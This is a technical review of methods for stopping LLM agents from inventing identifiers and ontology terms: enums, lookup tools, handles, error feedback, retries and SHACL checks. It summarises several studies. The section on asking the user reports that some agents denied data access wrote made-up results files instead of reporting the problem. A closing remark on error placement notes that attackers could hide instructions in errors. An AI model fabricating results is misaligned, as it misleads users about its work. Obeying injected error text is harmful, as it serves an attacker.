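Anthropic's *Structured outputs* states no limit on the number of enum values, as of December 2026. It limits a request to 20 strict tools, 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that accept more than one type. The service also caps the size of the grammar, the compiled form of the schema that it uses to block tokens, and stops compiling after 180 seconds. Google Cloud's *Structured output* warns that enums with many values can make the service reject a schema, but gives no threshold. In *Error with too many enums in structured output*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Gemini 2.5 Flash reported that a list of about 100 options failed but a list of three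 worked. This is a single report about a 2025 model, so the current limit may be quite different.

Anthropic's service has some other restrictions that matter for identifiers:

- Strict mode does not guarantee capitalisation. Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3" when the enum contains "Conversation topic 3". This mostly affects words that follow a space, so codes like S4 should be safe, but Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when they compare values.
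- The service keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, and a change to the list forces it to compile the schema again. A list of open orders that changes every minute would cause a delay on almost every request.
- Developers must not put protected health information in an enum, because the service stores schemas separately from messages and without the same protections. This could rule out an enum of patient numbers.
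- A refusal, or an answer that reaches the length limit, may not match the schema at all.

There is less evidence on how accurately models choose from a long list. Chethan writes that models handle larger enums without losing accuracy, but gives no data, and none of the six test configurations had more than 14 stations or 28 failure codes. A result from Luo and colleagues suggests that accuracy can fall. When they removed the fine-tuned model and gave ChatGPT every path of up to two links, its F1 score fell from 73.2 to 52.9 on WebQSP and from 60.9 to 37.5 on Complex WebQuestions. ChatGPT is an old model, and choosing among paths is harder than choosing among labelled stations, so current models would probably lose less accuracy. A company with hundreds of options should still test its own list before relying on it.

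A long list also takes up context. An enum of 15,000 characters would be roughly 4,000 tokens without labels. Google Cloud counts the schema towards the model's input limit. Anthropic notes in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* that tool definitions and results can take up more than 50,000 tokens before an agent reads a request, and recommends loading tools only when the agent needs them.

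### Looking up the code

With a large ontology, it is usually better to let the model name a concept in words and have a program find the code, because language models are much better at naming concepts than at recalling codes. The program searches the ontology's labels and synonyms and returns one or more candidates.

*Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)*, by Caufield, Hegde and colleagues (2024), describes an early system of this kind that turns text into database records. For the ingredient "garlic powder (2 tablespoons)", SPIRES prompts the model to fill in a template with a food item and an amount. The model writes "garlic powder", and a separate search program finds its code in the food ontology FoodOn, FOODON:03301844, so the model doesn't have to write the code itself. SPIRES then checks that the code has a permitted prefix and, if the developer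 has restricted the field further, that it belongs to the permitted part of the ontology.

Caufield and colleagues tested the lookup on 100 random terms from each of three ontologies, using two models that are now old.

| Ontology | SPIRES with GPT-3.5 | SPIRES with GPT-4-turbo | GPT-3.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 98 | 97 | 3 |
| Mouse anatomy (EMAPA) | 100 | 100 | gave codes from a human anatomy ontology |
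| Diseases (MONDO) | 97 | 18 | 1 at most |

GPT-4-turbo alone did no better. It returned no codes for the first two ontologies, responding instead that it had no access to the databases, and got at most one disease code right.

The scores of 97 and above make lookup seem easier than it is. The terms were the ontologies' own labels, so the search would usually succeed if the model passed them on unchanged. Real users write phrases like "the bonding station" or "kidney formation", which may not match any label or synonym.

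Caufield and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-turbo scored 18 because it sometimes misread where a name began or ended. For example, it shortened "UV-induced skin damage, susceptibility to" to "skin damage". A search for the shortened name can return nothing, or a real code for a broader condition. GPT-3.5 scored 97 on the same terms, so a more capable model does not necessarily make lookup more reliable.

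An agent can use the same method through a search tool. It calls `find_station("bonding")`, receives S4, and puts S4 in the next call. But the agent may skip the search, as some did in *AgentAbstain*. *Natural Identifier*, a design pattern from Arcade, a company that sells agent tools, avoids this by moving the search inside the tool, so the agent never supplies a code. For example, a messaging tool accepts an email address, a username or a display name, finds the system's own code, and returns the possible matches if the name is ambiguous.

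Retrieval gives weaker protection when the model still has to copy the identifier. In *BIOGEN*, Hossain, Shoeibi and colleagues (2026) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, to explain ten groups of *Salmonella* genes and cite its sources. They counted an explanation as unverifiable if it had no properly formatted identifier, such as a PubMed number. The rate fell from 0.10 when the model worked from memory to 0.00 when the software first retrieved records from PubMed and UniProt.

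That is a difference of one explanation out of ten. The test was also lenient, because an explanation passed if it contained a single well-formed identifier, whether or not that identifier supported the claims around it. In another of the paper's experiments, which used retrieval without BIOGEN's checking agents, the rate was 1.00, meaning that no explanation contained an acceptable identifier. This conflicts with the paper's finding that retrieval alone brought the rate to zero. Four other agent frameworks, using the same model and retrieved evidence, had rates between 0.1 and 1.0 across five sets of bacterial data. A model that has the right identifiers in its context may still leave them out, so it is safer for a program to insert them, as in SPIRES.

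### Readable names and short handles

Tools often return opaque codes that the agent needs for its next step. A customer search might return five records, each with a UUID, and the agent then has to copy the right UUID exactly. The program running the agent can instead replace the UUIDs with names or with numbers from 0 to 4, and keep a table, hidden from the agent, that links each name or number to its UUID. When the agent selects record 2, the program looks up the UUID and sends it to the database. If the agent selects record 7, the program finds no such entry and rejects the call.

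Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends this approach and reports that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or with numbers starting from 0, significantly reduced hallucinations and made Claude more precise in retrieval tasks. It gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The finding is plausible for names, because they indicate what they refer to. The benefit of plain numbers is more surprising, since leading models copy random strings well. It may come from long tasks, in which an agent has to keep track of many similar strings.

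Anthropic also suggests letting the agent choose between a concise and a detailed response. In its example from the messaging service Slack, the detailed response uses 206 tokens and includes the codes needed for further calls, while the concise one uses 72 tokens and omits the codes.

The translation table lets the database keep its opaque codes, as McMurry and colleagues advise, while the agent sees names. But names can be ambiguous, because two customers may both be called Jane Smith. Numbers are unambiguous only while the table stays the same. If a second search reuses the numbers 0 to 4, an agent that still has the first list in its context may pick record 2 from that list and get the wrong customer. The program can prevent this by continuing the numbering from one search to the next.

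### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Size of the valid set | Context cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enum without strict mode | Tens to hundreds of values | The whole list in every request | None, though models usually comply |
| Constrained decoding | Up to 1,000 values at OpenAI, and far more with a company's own prefix tree | The whole list with a hosted model, and very little with a separate tree | The code exists, apart from refusals, cut-off answers and capitalisation |
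| Lookup | Hundreds of thousands | A short list of candidates, and often an extra call | The codes found exist, but the agent can ignore or miscopy them unless the tool inserts them |
| Names or handles | Whatever the tool has just returned | Often less than the original codes | The program can reject any handle it did not issue |

These guarantees depend on the ontology being up to date, and none ensures that the code belongs to the thing the user meant. For a short, stable list, such as six stations, a strict enum with labels is probably the best choice. For thousands of customers, the tool should accept a name and look up the code itself.

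When a search returns several plausible matches, the program can combine these methods by numbering up to ten candidates from 0 to 9, showing the agent their names, and using a strict enum of those ten digits for the next call. The enum contains no patient data and never changes, so Anthropic's service does not have to recompile the schema. Because each digit is normally a single token, the mask keeps the model's relative preferences among complete options, which avoids the distortion in the BOLT-1 example. An eleventh value for "none of these" would let the agent reject all the candidates when the search has missed the right record.

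## How does returning the valid set help an agent correct itself?

A validator can reject BOND-1 before the query runs, but the user still needs an answer about the bonding station. If the rejection lists the valid codes, the agent may be able to choose the right one and try again. How much this helps depends mostly on whether the agent already had those codes when it made the call.

### Resolve, contextualize and annotate

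Chethan divides the work into three operations. The orchestrator, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, makes sure every call goes through them.

- `resolve` looks up the value in the current ontology. It returns either the matching entry, called a node, or an error containing the valid set.
- `contextualize` collects what the ontology records about the node, such as its failure codes and the regulations that apply to it.
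- `annotate` attaches that context and the ontology's version to the result.

In simplified form:

```python
def run_call(tool, station_id, version):
    node = resolve(station_id, version)
    if is_error(node):
        return node                  # carries the valid set
    context = contextualize(node, version)
    result = tool.query(node, context)
    return annotate(result, context, version)
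```

The BOND-1 call would go through this code as follows:

1. The agent calls `get_station_performance` with the value BOND-1.
2. `resolve` finds no such station and returns an error listing S1 to S6. The query does not run.
3. The agent reads the error and calls the tool again with S4.
4. `resolve` returns the node for S4. `contextualize` adds its failure codes, which cover voids in the bond line, faulty curing and surface contamination, and the requirement for NADCAP certification.
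5. The query runs, and `annotate` labels the result with this context and the ontology version.

The context can also change the query. The same question about throughput at S4 draws on certification records in the aerospace plant and batch records in the pharmaceutical plant. All calls in one conversation must use the same version of the ontology, so the meaning of S4 cannot change halfway through.

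The trace shows how the system is meant to work. Chethan's experiment compared enums with free text and allowed no retries, so it did not measure how often an agent picks S4 after a rejection. The error in Chethan's example lists only the codes, so the agent would still need the labels, in the error or in the tool's description.

### What the list adds to a bare rejection

An error message that contains only "invalid" rules out one string, so the agent has to guess again. It might try BOND-01 or BONDING-1, neither of which is closer to S4.

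Tesseract Academy's *The missing box* describes a model the organisation fine-tuned to write data using terms from the IES4 ontology. A repair loop reported invalid terms back to the model. On scenarios like those in the training data, the loop raised conformance to 100%. On new scenarios, the model kept inventing plausible spellings, and the loop stalled when the model could not guess the correct one. The post doesn't report how often this happened or any test of a loop that listed the valid terms.

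The best controlled comparison is *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026). Ray and Goyal gave two models 50 small text-adventure games and varied only the feedback. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and if the game rejected one, the model received feedback and could try again, with at most four attempts in total.

| Feedback after a rejected command | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama 3.1 8B |
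|---|---|---|
| The game's error message | 14 | 8 |
| The rejected command and its position | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in JSON | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from giving the model the list of valid commands. Telling it the location of the error helped very little, and presenting the list in JSON rather than prose made almost no difference.

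In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The feedback listed the valid commands, including `take spork from type 4 chest`, and the model used that command in its next plan and won. Its first plan had included the right action but not the exact string the game expected, which is also the problem with S4. The comparison is imperfect because the game's commands were readable, while station codes are opaque. Both models are also small and date from 2024.

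Newer models show a similar pattern on other kinds of work. *Seq@K* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on tasks graded against a list of criteria. When the models learned only whether an attempt had passed, they fixed 28% to 37% of the criteria they had failed, which was no better than a fresh attempt. They fixed 70% to 77% with comments from a critic that could see the criteria, but only 26% to 44% when the critic could not see them. The result suggests that feedback helps when it contains information the model lacks, although these tasks were not tool calls.

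### When the list adds little

In three other experiments, the model already had the valid values, and the wording of the error message made little or no difference.

*What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis et al., 2026) compares two kinds of feedback for models that write graph database queries. When a query failed, the model received either the database's raw error message or a hint from another model that had checked the query against the schema. Across 1,917 failed queries, the corrected query gave exactly the right result 19.9% of the time with the raw error and 20.9% with the hint. Prokopiou and colleagues conclude that developers should invest in detecting failures rather than in elaborate feedback. But in both cases the model's prompt already contained the full schema, including every valid label and relationship type, so the hint mostly pointed to information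 the model already had.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, gave agents tasks that named the right resource, replaced its identifier in the agent's call with a nonexistent one, such as -999999, and returned one of six error texts. Five recent OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, recovered in 97% to 99% of cases with every text, including the bare "Operation failed." The value -999999 was obviously wrong, and the agents only had to copy the right identifier from the task. The user who asked about "the bonding station" had not supplied the code S4, so a bare error would probably have been much less useful in that case.

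The third experiment is less informative. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) gave a very small model, with half a billion parameters, a schema of the permitted values. The model averaged 3.72 invalid calls whether or not it also received detailed error messages. It completed no tasks under any condition, so the test could not have shown whether better error messages help an agent finish its work.

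Together these results suggest that returning the valid set is most useful when the agent has not seen it, either because the list is too long for the tool's description or because it has changed since the conversation began. If the tool already has a labelled enum of six stations, repeating the list in an error should add little.

Checking the identifier first also makes an empty result easier to interpret. In Prokopiou and colleagues' data, the correct answer was empty for 12% of the queries their system tried to repair. A loop that treats every empty result as a mistake may keep changing a correct query until it returns something. If `resolve` has already accepted S4, zero rows can mean the station had no failures that week, although another part of the query could still be wrong.

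### Gecko and Try, Check and Retry

Two 2026 systems also check tool calls and let the model retry, and both improved accuracy. However, they check for other things, so neither provides direct evidence about returning a valid set.

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a model try its calls in a simulation before it uses the real tools. Fixed rules first check that the tool exists and that the parameters have the right names, types and permitted values. A second language model then checks for values that don't fit the tool's description, such as "Apple Inc." where the tool expects the stock symbol AAPL. In a test, the rules caught every formal error and the second model caught 63% to 71% of the semantic errors. Neither rejected a correct call.

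If a call passes, another model simulates a plausible response. At the end of the rehearsal, a judge model checks whether the plan has completed the task. If it hasn't, the first model gets the judge's comments and tries again. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, the whole system raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 81.1% and GPT-4o's from 76.9% to 84.6%.

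The argument checks contributed only a small part of Gecko's improvement. On a set of longer tasks, GPT-4o scored 61.0% alone and 72.0% with Gecko. Removing the argument checks lowered the score to 70.5%, while removing the judge's comments lowered it to 61.5%.

Gecko would probably not catch BOND-1 if the schema accepted any string. The simulation has no list of the plant's stations, so it might even return invented performance figures for BOND-1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, and they used the real tools for lookups in tests that relied on hidden customer and flight records. An enum from an ontology would let Gecko catch the error, because BOND-1 would then break a formal rule.

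*Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, choosing among many tools. The system divides the tools into small groups and has the model propose a call from each group. A checker discards any proposal that names a nonexistent tool, has a wrong or missing parameter name, or includes a value of the wrong type. The model then makes its final choice from the tools whose proposals passed.

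With 20 tools to choose from, this raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 25.1 points, from 29.5% to 54.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained only 4.1 points. Removing the check eliminated the gain for a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 64.8% with the full system, 52.2% without the check and 53.5% with no system. But the checker looks only at a value's type, so BOND-1 would pass as a string. The model also retries without an error message, choosing again from a shorter list of tools.

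### How many retries?

An agent that can always retry may keep going when it should stop. According to Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Kraishan saw agents call the same tool at least three times in a row in as many as 22.2% of trials.

Chethan's orchestrator allows three rounds of tool calls per question. This limit reduced the average number of calls per question from 11 to 4. Some rounds must have contained several calls, since the average is higher than three. Chethan compared the answers given with and without the limit to 24 questions with known results and found no factual differences. In three cases, the level of detail changed, for example from daily to weekly figures.

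This result was measured, but it covers the total number of calls, and Chethan does not report how many of the 11 were attempts to repair an error. It therefore shows that the limit saved calls with little apparent harm, but it does not establish that three is the right number of attempts. A rejection also uses a round, so an agent that guesses BOND-1 and then corrects it to S4 has one round left for follow-up queries.

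Other studies also suggest that a few attempts are enough. Ray and Goyal raised the limit from four attempts to eight on 15 of their games. With only the error message, neither Qwen nor Llama won more games. With the list of valid commands, Qwen went from 11 wins to 12 and Llama from 9 to 11. In a test of Gecko on simple tasks, up to three retries raised accuracy from 92.25% to 96.5%, and most of the gain came from the first retry. The average time per task rose from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds.

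An agent can safely retry a call that the validator rejected before it reached the business system, because nothing has happened yet. But after a timeout, a payment may already have gone through, and repeating the call could duplicate it.

### Repairs that go wrong

A retry can also replace an invalid identifier with a valid but wrong one. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and invents the station code in 43 of them, the rate Chethan measured for free text. The validator rejects all 43 and returns the list of stations. Assume the agent then picks the right station 90% of the time, a made-up figure because nobody has measured the rate for this kind of error. The retries would fix about 39 calls and leave about 4 with a valid code for the wrong station.

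The validator accepts those four, so their errors are no longer visible. With six stations and no labels, an agent that picked at random would repair only about 7 of the 43 calls and choose the wrong station in about 36. In that case, it would be better for the agent to stop after the rejection.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the retry picks the right entity, *b* the benefit of a correct result and *c* the cost of a wrong one that nobody notices. If we count a visible failure as zero, retrying is worthwhile when

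*p* · *b* > (1 − *p*) · *c*

When *p* is 90%, the hidden error can cost up to nine times what the correct result is worth. This is probably acceptable for a chart of last week's non-conformances, but not for a payment to a supplier.

The context that `annotate` adds can make such mistakes easier to notice. If the answer is headed "S3, Riveting", a user who asked about bonding can see that something is wrong.

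### Writing the error message

Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to software. MCP provides a flag, `isError`, for failed calls, and Woo and colleagues note that the agent's software should pass the flagged result to the model. Xu and Wu report that the specification describes these errors as feedback that lets the model correct itself and retry.

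The flag does not explain how to fix the call. In an audit that Woo and colleagues cite, typed fields in MCP results flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never gave a cause or a repair. The developer therefore has to put the valid values in the text of the message:

```json
{
  "isError": true,
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "There is no station BOND-1. The stations are
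             S1 CNC milling, S2 drilling, S3 riveting,
             S4 bonding, S5 non-destructive testing and
             S6 final assembly. Call this tool again with
             the right code. If none fits, ask the user."
  }]
}
```

If an error message suggests a next step, the agent should be able to take it with its own tools. Xu and Wu found that after a service rejected a call for exceeding its rate limit, only 6% of agents recovered when the message was "Wait before retrying.", compared with 88% when it named the call to repeat. When a login had expired, adding an instruction to run a terminal command lowered recovery from 82% to 45%, although the agents had a login tool that would have solved the problem. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%, apparently because it took the instruction literally and gave up when it could not follow it. The wording made no difference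 for invalid identifiers in the same study, so applying this advice to them is an assumption.

Where the error appears can matter too, at least for open models. Woo and colleagues tested errors that named the value to change. When the error stayed in the tool's result, five of six models made the right correction in only 2% to 80% of cases. The same five were right almost every time when the software moved the error into a note in the user's message and removed the failed call. But removing the failed call made Llama models keep calling tools when they should have stopped. Keeping the failed call and adding the note in a new user message worked best overall. Putting errors in user messages creates a security risk, because a model may give that text more authority than text from a tool, and an attacker could hide instructions in an error.

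### Long lists and private records

A company with 10,000 customers cannot list them all in an error message, and there is little evidence on what to return instead. Ray and Goyal returned the first 12 valid commands in the game's own order and did not test longer or ranked lists, so the advice in this part is based on design reasoning, not test results.

Returning the valid codes spelled most like the rejected one works for typing errors but can mislead an agent that has invented a code. Suppose a user asks about the "bonding station" in a plant with stations S3, S4 and BOLT-1, and the agent invents the code BOND-1. The closest match is BOLT-1, which differs by only two letters. Searching the labels for the user's own words is better. The validator may receive only the code, so the tool could have a second parameter for the name of the thing the agent is looking for, or the error could direct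 the agent to `find_station`. An incomplete list should be labelled as incomplete, because otherwise the agent may assume that the right record does not exist and settle for the nearest one.

Returning the valid set can also reveal private information. If a mistyped patient number brings back a list of real patients, anyone who can use the agent can collect names by entering wrong numbers on purpose. The software should therefore return only the records that the person using the agent is allowed to see. It should check that person's permissions rather than those of the agent's own account, which are often broader.

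If a tool returns "no such patient" for one number and "access denied" for another, a user can find out which numbers exist by trying them, so the tool should return the same message in both cases. Any total, such as "10 of 4,212 matches", should count only records the user may see.

However, filtering can remove the right answer from the list. If a user asks about a customer whose record they are not allowed to see, the agent may pick a similar name that is listed. A filtered list therefore needs a "none of these" option even more than a full one does.

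### When to ask the user

An agent should usually ask the user when no candidate fits, when two fit equally well, or when the action would be hard to undo. A question such as "Do you mean Jane Smith in Leeds or Jane Smith in York?" takes a few seconds to answer, while a refund to the wrong customer may take days to correct. If the agent runs out of retries, it should report that it could not identify the record.

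Agents do not always report a problem to the user without prompting. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks in which a data service refused access, and ran each task once with each of two Qwen3 models. The smaller model reported the problem in four of its six runs and the larger one in three. In the remaining runs, the agent wrote a file of results that it must have made up, since it had no data. When the software added a note that a retry would not help and that the agent should tell the user, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and made up nothing. The test was small and covered refused access rather than invalid identifiers, but the same kind of instruction is easy to add to an error when the list contains no suitable match.

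## How are invented terms caught when an agent writes graph data?

Some agents write to a company's records as well as read them. For example, an agent might read suppliers' catalogues and store the prices in a knowledge graph. If it invents a term, the error stays in the graph, and later queries that use the correct term will miss the record.

Many knowledge graphs use RDF, a format that stores each fact as a triple: a subject, a predicate and an object. A class is a kind of thing, such as an offer. A property is an attribute or relation, such as a price, and takes the predicate's place in the triple. The following record, adapted from an example in Tesseract Academy's *The open-world hole*, describes one offer in four triples:

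```turtle
shop:offer17
    rdf:type             schema:Offer ;
    rdf:type             schema:MerchandiseOffer ;
    schema:price         "20.00" ;
    schema:priceBracket  "budget" .
```

`rdf:type` gives the offer's class. The prefix `schema:` marks terms from schema.org, a public vocabulary for describing things on web pages. Schema.org has the class `Offer` and the property `price`, but no `MerchandiseOffer` or `priceBracket`. A model might write `priceBracket` instead of `priceRange`, which does exist.

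### The open-world assumption

OWL, the formal ontology language, makes the open-world assumption, which treats a statement missing from the data as unknown rather than false. If a plant's graph records no NADCAP certificate for station S4, an OWL reasoner will not conclude that S4 has none, because the graph may be incomplete. A program that makes the closed-world assumption, as most ordinary databases do, would conclude that S4 has no certificate.

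Likewise, if an ontology does not declare `priceBracket`, a reasoner treats it as an unknown property. This suits the web, where anyone can publish new terms and combine them with other people's data. It is less suitable for checking an agent's work, because an invented term looks like a real one declared elsewhere.

### Why a shape can pass an invented class

Developers often check RDF data with SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language. A SHACL shape selects certain nodes in the graph, called its targets, and sets rules for them. This one requires every offer to have a price:

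```turtle
shop:OfferShape
    rdf:type        sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass  schema:Offer ;
    sh:property     [ sh:path schema:price ; sh:minCount 1 ] .
```

The validator selects `offer17` because it is an `Offer`, finds a price, and reports that the record conforms. No rule mentions `MerchandiseOffer` or `priceBracket`, so the validator never checks them.

The result is worse if the agent writes `MerchandiseOffer` as the only class. The graph does not define `MerchandiseOffer` as a kind of `Offer`, so the shape does not select the record, which would pass even without a price.

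This gap comes from SHACL's targets. SHACL treats the data as complete, but it does not treat the shapes as a complete list of permitted terms. Tesseract Academy attributes the gap to SHACL being "open-world", which is misleading. *SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies* (Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus, 2025) explains that SHACL makes the closed-world assumption about data. If an offer has no price in the graph, the validator reports a violation and does not allow for a price recorded elsewhere.

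SHACL is therefore good at catching omissions. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes a system in which one language model builds a graph about machine-learning models from published sources, and a second corrects the graph using SHACL's reports. In one case, the graph did not name the dataset used to pre-train a model. SHACL reported the gap, the second language model added the missing triple from the sources, and the next check passed.

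### Do closed shapes solve the problem?

SHACL already has stricter settings. With `sh:closed`, a shape rejects any property that its author has not listed. With `sh:in`, it accepts only values from a given list, like an enum, and an author can apply this to `rdf:type` to limit the classes. The table shows what each setting would do with the invented terms in the example.

| Shape | `priceBracket` on an offer | `MerchandiseOffer` as a second class | `MerchandiseOffer` as the only class |
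|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shape for offers | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The same shape, closed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Closed, with a list of permitted classes | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Closed, with lists of all real classes and properties, for every node that has a class | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The last row follows from the rules in *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a working draft from the web standards body W3C. A shape can target every node that has a given property, so targeting `rdf:type` selects every node with a class. A program could generate the two lists from the ontology. The `rdf:type` target would miss nodes with no class, but a broader kind of target in the draft could select those too.

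Tesseract Academy's *SHACL validates shapes, not vocabulary* raises a practical objection to closed shapes. Whoever writes one has to list every permitted property and keep the list current, and a correct record fails if it uses a term from another ontology that nobody listed. This is common in biology, where ontologies import terms from one another. The `sh:ByTypes` setting in the W3C draft reduces the work by collecting the permitted properties from a node's classes and their parent classes, but it does not check whether the classes themselves exist.

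Tesseract Academy also writes that SHACL's core language cannot express the Academy's own check. This may be true of the exact check, which ignores terms from other vocabularies, but generated lists can approximate it. The objection is partly right because the shapes people usually write do not catch invented terms, though SHACL can.

### The closed-world vocabulary check

Tesseract Academy's alternative is a separate check that runs alongside SHACL. It collects every predicate and every class in the new data, keeps those whose prefix belongs to the ontology, and looks each one up in the list of declared terms. If *T* is the set of terms in the data, *N* the set of all possible terms under the ontology's prefixes, and *D* the set of declared terms, the invented terms are

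(*T* ∩ *N*) \ *D*

In the example, *T* contains `rdf:type` and the four `schema:` terms. The check ignores `rdf:type`, which belongs to a different vocabulary. It finds `Offer` and `price` in the list and rejects the other two, `MerchandiseOffer` and `priceBracket`.

The check looks only at chosen prefixes, so a company can still combine schema.org with its own terms. But an invented `shop:priceBracket` would pass unless the developer added `shop:` to those prefixes. The check also covers only classes and properties, not individual things, so a triple about station BOND-1 would pass if its class and property were real, whether or not the station existed.

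Tesseract Academy tested the check on three public vocabularies: schema.org, the British government's IES4, and a pair of biological ontologies, PATO and RO. For each, it generated 100 clean graphs and 100 copies with one or two invented terms added.

| Vocabulary | Declared classes and properties | Invented terms added | Altered graphs passed by SHACL | Altered graphs caught by the check | False alarms on clean graphs |
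|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| schema.org | 2,454 | 136 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| IES4 | 714 | 134 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| PATO and RO | 3,648 | 148 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 |

Ordinary hand-written SHACL shapes accepted all 300 graphs that contained the 418 invented terms, while the vocabulary check caught all 300. The check's perfect scores follow from the test's design. Tesseract Academy planted the terms after confirming that each was absent from the vocabulary, so a membership test was bound to catch them. The clean graphs used only declared terms, so the check could not raise a false alarm. The benchmark confirms that the software works as intended, but it does not measure how often models invent terms or how often the check would reject correct data. Tesseract Academy also built the tool it tested, and it plans to repeat the test with real model output.

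### Real models and incomplete ontologies

Tesseract Academy's *Fluency is saturated. Correctness is not* uses real output from nine models, which were asked to write 30 known links between genes and diseases as RDF, using the Biolink Model, a vocabulary for biomedical graphs. Of the seven models that wrote well-structured data every time, Claude Opus and Qwen3-Coder-30B invented no terms. Llama 3.2 3B invented 49 and Qwen2.5-3B invented 65, about half of the terms each of those two wrote.

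The models had more trouble with opaque codes than with Biolink's terms, which are readable words. When the models had to supply the Gene Ontology code for a named process, Qwen3-Coder-30B got none right and invented seven-digit codes. Claude Haiku succeeded on 20% of these tasks, Sonnet on 85% and Opus on 100%. The comparison between Claude and the other models is not quite fair, because the Claude models ran through a command-line program that loaded the test computer's own settings.

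Claude Sonnet invented no terms but passed only 73% of the original 30 tasks. It failed the others because it left out the disease's class. A vocabulary check would miss that error, but a SHACL shape could catch it, which is a good reason to use both.

False alarms are a bigger problem with real ontologies than the benchmark suggests, because many ontologies omit terms that their own data use. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) cites a survey of public linked data in which 14.3% of triples used properties that none of the collected vocabularies defined. The paper also reports four undeclared properties in Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, each of which appeared between 15,032 and 90,295 times. In a private graph of nearly a billion triples, 94.2% used an identifier other than the ontology's own, mostly because someone had renamed a term.

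When Orzechowski and colleagues used ontologies to check database queries, the rule that every term must be declared caused more false alarms than any other. A company can look for valid terms missing from its ontology by running the check on data it already trusts, and add them before it starts rejecting an agent's work.

### Building the ontology into the tools

These checks all examine triples after the agent has written them. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead turns the ontology into a set of tools. The agent can create or change entities only by calling these tools, so it cannot write triples directly.

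1. GPT-5 reads the ontology and writes Python functions that create its kinds of entity and the links between them.
2. The system publishes these functions as tools through MCP.
3. The agent reads a document and calls the tools to record what it finds. Each tool checks the values against the ontology before it adds anything to the graph.
4. If a value breaks a rule, the tool returns an error explaining why, and the agent tries again.

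An agent working this way could not create a `MerchandiseOffer`, because no tool would exist for it. It also doesn't have to make up identifiers for new entities, since ordinary code generates them.

In one example, a chemistry paper described heating a mixture "at 120 C". The agent entered the unit as "C", which the ontology does not permit. The tool rejected the call and returned the valid units, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin", and the agent corrected the unit on its second attempt.

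Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 30 papers about making metal–organic polyhedra, cage-like molecules built from metal and organic parts. GPT-4.1 read the papers and GPT-4o called the tools. The researchers compared the resulting graphs with 6,705 items that people had recorded by hand. They then repeated the test with the validation feedback turned off.

| Type of information | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without feedback |
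|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical building units | 0.762 | 0.780 | 0.771 | 0.768 |
| Characterisation data | 0.868 | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Synthesis steps | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.572 |
| Reaction chemicals | 1.000 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| All items together | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 | not reported |

Precision is the share of the system's entries that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that it found. The overall F1 of 0.826 pools all the items (a micro-average), so it mostly reflects the synthesis steps, which made up 74% of them. Averaging the four categories equally gives 0.785.

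All 393 reaction chemicals that the system recorded were correct, but it missed another 282. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it skipped chemicals whose names varied from one paper to another. The tools can reject a bad entry, but they cannot flag a chemical that the agent never tried to record.

An entry can also be wrong even if it satisfies the ontology. If a paper gives a temperature of 120 degrees and the agent enters 130, the tool accepts the entry because the number and unit are both valid. Among the synthesis steps, 857 of the system's items did not match the human records.

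Removing the feedback lowered the F1 score for synthesis steps from 0.843 to 0.572 but changed the other scores by at most 0.012. Most of the drop came from lower recall. Without feedback, the agent more often numbered steps inconsistently, split them unnecessarily, or left placeholder values. The feedback covered required fields, units and the order of steps, so the result is good evidence that such feedback helps an agent write complete records.

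The test with feedback turned off is much weaker evidence about invented terms, because the agent still had to use the generated tools. Zhou and colleagues report no run in which it wrote triples without them, so we can't tell how many invented terms the tools prevented, or whether checking the vocabulary afterwards would have worked as well. The method also depends on GPT-5 translating the ontology into code correctly, because any rule it leaves out is not enforced.

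The cost was modest. Generating the tools and prompts cost $5.70, and processing each paper cost $3.35 on average.

### Checking for contradictions

An agent can also use real terms to write something impossible. Suppose it records that the supervisor of station S4 is station S3. The property "supervisor" and both stations exist, so the record passes a vocabulary check. But if the ontology states that every supervisor is a person and that no person is a station, an OWL reasoner can detect the contradiction. The reasoner needs both rules because, with only the first, it would conclude under the open-world assumption that S3 is a person.

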